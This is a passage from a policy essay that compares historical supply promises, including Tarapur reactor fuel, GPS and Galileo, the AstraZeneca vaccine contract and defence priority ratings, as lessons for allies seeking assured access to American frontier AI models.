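The 1958 agreement still lets each government refuse to share information or material. Under the amended text in Butler's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004), a government shares only if it decides that doing so will promote its own defence without unreasonable risk, and it must follow its own laws. Cooperation has risen and fallen since 1958, according to NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024). The agreement has still survived for 68 years, and a 2024 amendment removed the need to renew it every ten years. Its wording obliges the two countries to do little, so it has probably lasted because both keep gaining from it.

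An ally cut off from AI would struggle to recover as Britain did, because British scientists had learned a good deal about how to build a bomb by working on the Manhattan Project. A health ministry that has used an American model for ten years has learned almost nothing about how to train one.

### Fuel for India's Tarapur reactors

India had a much more exact promise than Britain, in a published agreement that bound the American government itself. In 1963 the United States agreed to support a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, with two General Electric reactors. According to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, a favourable loan from the American Export-Import Bank led India to turn down a French offer that came without inspections.

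*The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1971) reproduces the agreement. The United States agreed to sell India "all requirements" of enriched uranium for the station for thirty years, up to a fixed total. India agreed to use no other supplier's fuel and to accept inspections. The agreement made equipment exports subject to American laws and licences, but its article on fuel had no such condition.

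It also limited India's stock of American fuel to one full load for the reactors plus whatever both governments thought necessary for continuous operation. India therefore could not build up a large reserve and depended on regular deliveries.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period, the act banned fuel exports to countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not define as nuclear-weapon states, unless they accepted inspections of all their peaceful nuclear facilities. India refused. Its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, later argued that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement, according to *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982), a record of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house. The American negotiators replied that Congress would not agree. As with Britain, a later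 act of Congress in practice prevailed over the president's promise.

Deliveries had already become unreliable before the act took effect. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told parliament in March 1978 that 7.6 tonnes of enriched uranium due the previous September had not arrived and that Tarapur had reduced its output. President Carter had promised the shipment on a visit to India, but the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to license it. The commission had twice failed to decide on a request for public hearings because two members were absent. Desai felt bound not to buy elsewhere while the Americans were only late and had not refused, according to Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States to Put Off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978). India's commitment to a single supplier therefore did it more harm during the delay than it would have after a refusal.

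Carter authorised that shipment himself in April 1978 through *Executive Order 12055*. In its *Memorandum and Order* (1980), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two more, and Carter overruled it again. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. India nearly lost both shipments despite Carter's support, and Rao said it received only one.

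India had some leverage, though not the kind it had negotiated. It held about 200 tons of used American fuel, from which it could extract more than a ton of plutonium. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, wrote that India would consider itself free to reprocess this fuel if supply stopped. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), Carter gave this as one reason for sending more fuel. The threat worked at least once because Washington cared about what India might do with the old fuel. An ally cut off from an AI model has no equivalent leverage, because it holds no part of the model that the American government would want to control.

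France eventually took over supplying the station's fuel. In July 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed to end the dispute, and France considered supplying the fuel (The Christian Science Monitor's *US, India agree to end row over A-fuel supply*). India insisted that France take over on the 1963 terms. France and India announced a deal in November, according to ThePrint. But Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that France decided to stop when the original thirty-year agreement ended.

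### The second promise to India

In 2005, President Bush announced that he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India, reversing a policy from the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). India had learned from Tarapur, and the agreement text in the U.S. State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) includes almost everything the 1963 agreement lacked. The United States would help India get fuel from companies in several countries and support a fuel reserve large enough to protect its reactors from shortages over their lifetimes. If supplies still failed, the two governments would call together other suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain. In return, India would put its civilian facilities under permanent inspection.

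Bush's 2008 *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* described the fuel assurances as "political commitments" that the text did not make legally binding. Either country could end the agreement with a year's notice, and could stop cooperating at once if it decided that talks had failed. Compared with 1963, India got a better plan for a cut-off but a weaker promise that supply would continue. This was probably a good trade, because India could still use the reserve and the other suppliers if the United States changed its mind.

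Such a plan would be harder to copy for AI. An American reactor can run on uranium enriched in France, provided it is made into the right fuel rods. But if Washington restricts access to every American provider's newest models, no friendly country can supply an equivalent.

### GPS and Galileo

The United States never cut Europe off from the Global Positioning System (GPS), but Europe built a replacement anyway. The American armed forces run the GPS satellites. In 1983, after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, the Reagan administration offered the civilian signal free to the world. Congress later required the Defense Department to keep providing it without direct charges. Foreign users got a very reliable service, but no contract and no say in how the Americans ran it. Two British territories, Ascension Island and Diego Garcia, have long hosted GPS ground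 stations, but this gave Britain no control over the signal.

For years the US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold. But the United States said it could still deny the signal in a particular region when its security required it.

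In 1999 the European Commission had proposed Galileo, a civilian-run alternative to GPS. Its reasons included independence and the industry the system would create. Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, warned European ministers in 2001 that Galileo's planned signals could interfere with military GPS. In a 2004 agreement, the Europeans changed the signals so that American forces could jam Galileo's open service in a war zone without jamming their own military signal. Galileo gave Europe an alternative if the United States switched off GPS, but Europe still had to negotiate with the United States over Galileo's signals.

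Galileo began its first services in December 2016, 17 years after the proposal, and has cost more than €10 billion. In 2007, the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal worldwide. European competition may have encouraged this, although American civilian users wanted it too. The two systems now back each other up. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most phones and cars used GPS instead.

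Contributing to a shared system did not guarantee access to it either. Britain had paid about £1.2 billion towards Galileo but lost access to its encrypted service for governments when it left the EU. Allies who pool money for a joint AI model would need to agree in advance what a departing member may keep.

GPS resembles AI in one important way, because nobody can store next year's signal. But another billion receivers put no extra load on the satellites, so Americans lose nothing when Europeans use GPS, whereas a frontier model needs chips for every answer. A navigation satellite also stays useful for more than a decade, while a model that took 17 years to build would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

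### AstraZeneca's vaccine contract

The EU's dispute with AstraZeneca shows how far deliveries can fall short when only a company has promised them. In August 2020 the Commission signed a contract on behalf of the member states for 300 million doses of the company's Covid-19 vaccine, and agreed to pay €336 million in advance. Under the contract's estimated schedule, AstraZeneca would deliver 120 million doses by the end of March 2021 and the rest by the end of June. It delivered about 30 million by March and roughly 100 million by June.

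AstraZeneca blamed low yields at a European factory and noted that it had promised only "best reasonable efforts". The contract defined these as the efforts a similar company would make, given the urgent need for a pandemic vaccine. AstraZeneca's British factory network was working better, but Pascal Soriot, its chief executive, said that Britain had reached its agreement three months before the EU and that doses from the British plants had to go to Britain first.

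The EU contract weakened this defence. It counted British plants among those that AstraZeneca should use, and the company had declared that no other obligation would prevent it from fulfilling the contract. Britain, which did better, had paid for development and factories earlier, and the British plants had more time to fix their problems. Stronger wording does not explain the difference, because Britain's contract also promised only best reasonable efforts.

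The Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels in April 2021. On 18 June the court ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. It criticised AstraZeneca for not using its British capacity for the EU. But the Commission had asked for far more doses, and the judge did not give the EU priority over other customers. AstraZeneca said deliveries already under way would meet the order within days. In September the two sides settled on a new schedule until March 2022, with price reductions for late doses.

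The emergency ruling came eight weeks after the lawsuit was filed and almost five months after the company first warned of a large shortfall. By then the EU had solved most of its problem by buying from Pfizer and BioNTech. A host country that goes to court because its provider is short of chips should expect a similar delay. The earlier model clause, which requires the provider to cut its own training first, would at least avoid an argument about what counts as reasonable effort.

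The EU also had power over factories on its territory. From the end of January 2021 companies needed permission to export vaccines from the EU, and in March Italy blocked 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia, a friendly country that had also paid. The EU could keep finished doses but could not make a factory produce more. Hosting an AI data centre would give a country even less power over supply, because there is no finished stock to keep. People who had already been vaccinated also stayed protected if a later delivery failed, whereas a hospital loses the use of its AI system when the service stops.

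### Priority in defence orders

The Pentagon has security of supply arrangements with allied and partner governments, and India became the eighteenth partner in August 2024. Under each arrangement, either defence ministry can ask the other for help when its order is stuck behind other customers' orders. The arrangements are not legally binding, but they can lead to a binding order.

Suppose Norway's defence ministry urgently needs a part from an American missile maker and asks the Pentagon for support. If the Pentagon decides that the purchase serves American national defence, the Commerce Department can authorise a priority rating. The Defense Production Act then requires the company to put the order ahead of unrated work, and wilful refusal is a crime. But the American government has no duty to grant the rating, and an order with a higher rating still comes first.

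Partner countries usually offer the United States weaker help in return. Their companies typically sign a voluntary code of conduct and promise to make every reasonable effort to serve the Pentagon first. The system therefore binds an American company once an order is rated, but both governments and most foreign companies can refuse. Decisions about individual ratings are rarely public, so it is hard to judge how often Washington helps.

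The United States uses its power to rank foreign customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon told Switzerland that the Patriot air-defence systems it had ordered would arrive late because countries supporting Ukraine were getting priority. Switzerland had a purchase agreement and had already made payments.

A rating could help an AI host in a shortage. In the earlier example, a Pentagon order left the host with only 25 of its 30 reserved units. If the host's order were also rated, the provider would have to supply all 30 before serving its unrated customers. The legal definition of national defence includes help for foreign critical infrastructure, so an electricity grid's cyber-defenders might qualify for a rating, though an ordinary exporter or law firm probably would not.

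A rating does not replace an export licence, however, so it would have helped nobody in June 2026. A government that uses this system as a model for AI would need to ask for both together.

### The cases compared

| Case | Form of the promise | What interrupted access | The partner's alternatives | How access returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic cooperation | Secret agreements between leaders | Act of Congress, 1946 | Its own scientists and uranium | New law and agreement in 1958, after Britain built a bomb |
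| Tarapur fuel | Published thirty-year agreement | India's 1974 test and act of Congress, 1978 | Stored fuel, then France | French supply from 1982; new American agreement in 2008 |
| GPS | American policy, later a statute | No cut-off; reduced accuracy until 2000 | Building Galileo | Clinton restored accuracy; Galileo opened in 2016 |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | Company contract for "best reasonable efforts" | Low yields and priority for Britain | Other vaccines | Court order, then a settlement |
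| Defence supply arrangements | Non-binding, but can lead to a binding order | No well-known breach | Other arms makers | Does not apply |

In both nuclear cases, presidents made promises that Congress later made illegal, or nearly illegal, to keep. Congress had not approved the wartime promises to Britain, and it changed its mind about India after a nuclear test that alarmed much of the world. The June 2026 order came from the executive branch without any new law, so an AI guarantee faces both dangers. An access statute would protect an ally against the president, but a frightening misuse of a model could lead Congress to override that statute, as it overrode the Tarapur agreement after India's test.

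The partners also had more time than an AI customer would have; Anthropic's foreign users had a few hours. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused the two licences in May 1980, Gilinsky noted that India already had enough fuel to run Tarapur until the beginning of 1983. India could therefore negotiate for more than two years while the plant kept running.

A country cannot secure future access to frontier AI by storing open-weight models or an isolated copy of a frontier model, the way it can secure future electricity by storing fuel rods. The AI equivalent of India's lifetime fuel reserve would be a more modest stock of chips and tested open-weight models, enough to keep hospitals, ministries and power grids working while the government negotiates.
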